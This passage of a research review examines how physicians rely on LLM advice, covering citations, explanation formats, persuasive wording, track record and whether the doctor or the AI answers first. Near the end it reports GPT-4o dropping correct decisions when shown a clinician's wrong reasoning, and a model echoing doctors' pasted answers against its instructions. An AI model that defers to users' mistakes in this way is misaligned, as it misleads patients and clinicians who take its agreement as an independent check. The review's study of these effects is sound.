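Physicians usually gave up a right answer for CORA's when they saw support for CORA's answer, and almost never did when they saw none. Among the cases in the table, they found a supportive passage for 71% of CORA's right answers, but also for 48% of its wrong ones.

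These figures don't prove that a convincing citation makes doctors follow wrong advice, because the physicians rated the support themselves and the researchers did not randomly assign it. The physicians gave their ratings after seeing CORA's answer and just before making their final decision, so those who already found the answer plausible may have read the passages more generously. Physicians who were unsure of their own first answer may also have been more likely both to see support and to switch.

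The groups that received wrong advice were also small, with 23 and 25 decisions, so a single decision changes either percentage by about 4 points. The gap between 34.8% and 92.0% is too large to be explained by chance alone, but its true size is quite uncertain.

Physicians had some reason to rely on the citations. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most of the physician raters saw support in the citations, compared with 65.8% on the others. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing.

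The main problem with links for lay people seemed to be that most never opened them. Chanda and colleagues' physicians had to assess every passage, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. They still often thought the passages supported wrong answers, so getting people to look at sources won't be enough by itself. It is also unclear whether citations help doctors overall, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely cover the same topic.

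### Explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 radiologists in the United States to four groups. They all diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

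| | Diagnosis only | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% (top of the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without it | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Follow rate, right diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Follow rate, wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was itself right. For the list, the follow rates refer to the diagnosis at the top.)

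Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct GPT-4's errors. The follow rates barely support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. They followed right diagnoses somewhat more often with the reasoning. This pattern resembles Palod and colleagues' results with exam problems, where the model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones.

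The radiologists who saw the reasoning also got more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for much of their 7.2-point lead over the diagnosis-only group. One analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was right still found an advantage for the reasoning. Another found no significant advantage, but it excluded the cases where GPT-4 was right in some formats and wrong in others, so neither result is decisive.

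The list of five diagnoses did badly, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest this is because it looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. But the list's top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists might have made the same mistakes in some of the additional cases without GPT-4. They gave no answer before seeing GPT-4's, so the experiment doesn't show whether they followed it or would have agreed with it anyway.

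Earlier research is less favourable to explanations. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, by Umerenkov and colleagues, LLM explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. In the other, by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not prevent this.

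Doctors seem to resist bad explanations better than lay people do. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports on a dermatology experiment in which researchers gave participants deliberately poor explanations of an AI's answers. The explanations often made participants more confident in the AI's wrong answers, but trained clinicians were much harder to persuade. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department that is probably about the same experiment, suggests that physicians use an explanation to check their own thinking, while lay people are more likely to adopt it as their own.

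### Persuasive wording

Nobody appears to have compared what doctors do when they get the same medical advice in plain wording and in persuasive wording. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, some of whom named LLMs' fluent, plausible answers as a possible source of bias. Three recalled a case in which an LLM's output had nearly swayed them too much. Such interviews show that some doctors recognise the risk, but not how often it leads to mistakes.

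In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, asking GPT-4o to be persuasive did not make people rely on it more than a neutral explanation did. The wording should matter even less to doctors who can check the medical facts, though it could matter more to those working outside their speciality. General practitioners may often be in that position, and some of the German trainees thought the breadth of their work made them more likely to accept a suggestion without checking it.

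### Track record

The closest test of how clinicians respond to an AI's track record used mammograms and a simulated AI, not an LLM. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

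| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. Experience protected them somewhat, but in Küper and colleagues' experiment it seemed only to make dermatologists less willing to change their minds.

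The result looks much like the one in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where a run of right answers made people more likely to accept a wrong one. But Dratsch and colleagues had no group that began with wrong suggestions, so they can't show that the early correct suggestions caused the radiologists' later mistakes. No one has tested whether doctors learn to distrust an LLM that keeps making mistakes.

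### Who answers first

A hospital could ask its doctors to record their own answer before seeing the AI's, to keep them thinking independently. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI tool. When they had to record provisional findings before seeing the AI's, they agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, so they relied on it less but not more selectively. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

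The effect also appears with LLMs. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, especially when an LLM's explanation came first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the quality of doctors' work depends on whether they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. They built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis of a case with the doctor's and criticised both. Seventy US physicians, split between the two orders, worked through up to six written cases in an hour.

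Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it after answering with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the analysis. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's analysis first, which was statistically significant.

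Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first probably scored well partly because the AI was accurate. It scored 87% on its own, so physicians who deferred to it more would tend to score higher. Deferring to a less accurate AI could lower their scores. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial can't show whether answering first helps physicians catch them. When physicians did answer first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

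The trial reused the cases and scoring from an influential 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 barely helped. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the 50 physicians in that trial had median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Everett and colleagues credit their better result to designing the AI for collaboration, but their physicians were also more used to generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the 2024 trial.

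When the doctor goes first, the doctor's answer may influence the AI's. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians who went first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it didn't always follow them. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 cases where the doctor went first, compared with 3% of 29 cases where the AI went first. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

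In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o abandoned 31.2% of its correct decisions when researchers showed it a clinician's reasoning for a wrong answer, compared with 1.2% when they gave no reasoning. Reasoning for the right answer corrected 93.5% of its wrong decisions. Doctors can therefore make an AI's answers better or worse, but an AI that goes along with a mistaken doctor isn't much use as a check. A simple precaution would be for doctors to write down their own answer first and not show it to the AI until it has given its own.

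### From written cases to the clinic

Most of these experiments used written cases or images that already contained the relevant facts. In practice, doctors have to get those facts by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests. They also have less time, more responsibility and slower feedback, each of which could change how they use advice.

The feedback doctors get is often incomplete as well as late. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious mole is cancerous, but doctors rarely biopsy a mole that they and the AI both consider harmless. They may therefore learn about the AI's false alarms much sooner than about the cancers it misses. They could then fail to learn that an adviser is bad, like the participants in Jones and colleagues' study who got no feedback.

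Doctors could learn something about an AI's accuracy from how often it agrees with them, as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants apparently did, but only slowly. If doctors were as accurate as Küper and colleagues' dermatologists, and their errors were independent of the AI's, they would agree with an 80% accurate AI on only about one more lesion out of 24 than with a 60% accurate one.

Responsibility for a real patient might make doctors check advice more carefully. Most of the German trainees said that the decision remained theirs, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. But what people say about AI advice often doesn't match what they do with it. Responsibility could also make doctors defer to an AI, if they expect more blame for overruling correct advice than for following wrong advice. None of the experiments in this section made doctors responsible for the outcome,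 so they can't show which effect is stronger.

Doctors may not have time to check the AI's advice. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* also describes a trial in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions for written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, which would come to about 40 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. A busy doctor might skip the AI or accept its answer without reading the sources. Time pressure did not clearly make people less selective in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but these clinical experiments did not vary the time available.

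Some studies come closer to ordinary practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient, and it too reports a sign of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers compared the specialists' notes on patients who had and had not used the chatbot, and found no detectable differences in diagnoses, tests or treatments.

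They interpret this as strong evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. That is encouraging, but the notes could look the same if the specialists ignored the chatbot, or if it suggested what they would have done anyway. The comparison did not separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so it can't show whether the specialists relied on the chatbot when it was right and not when it was wrong.
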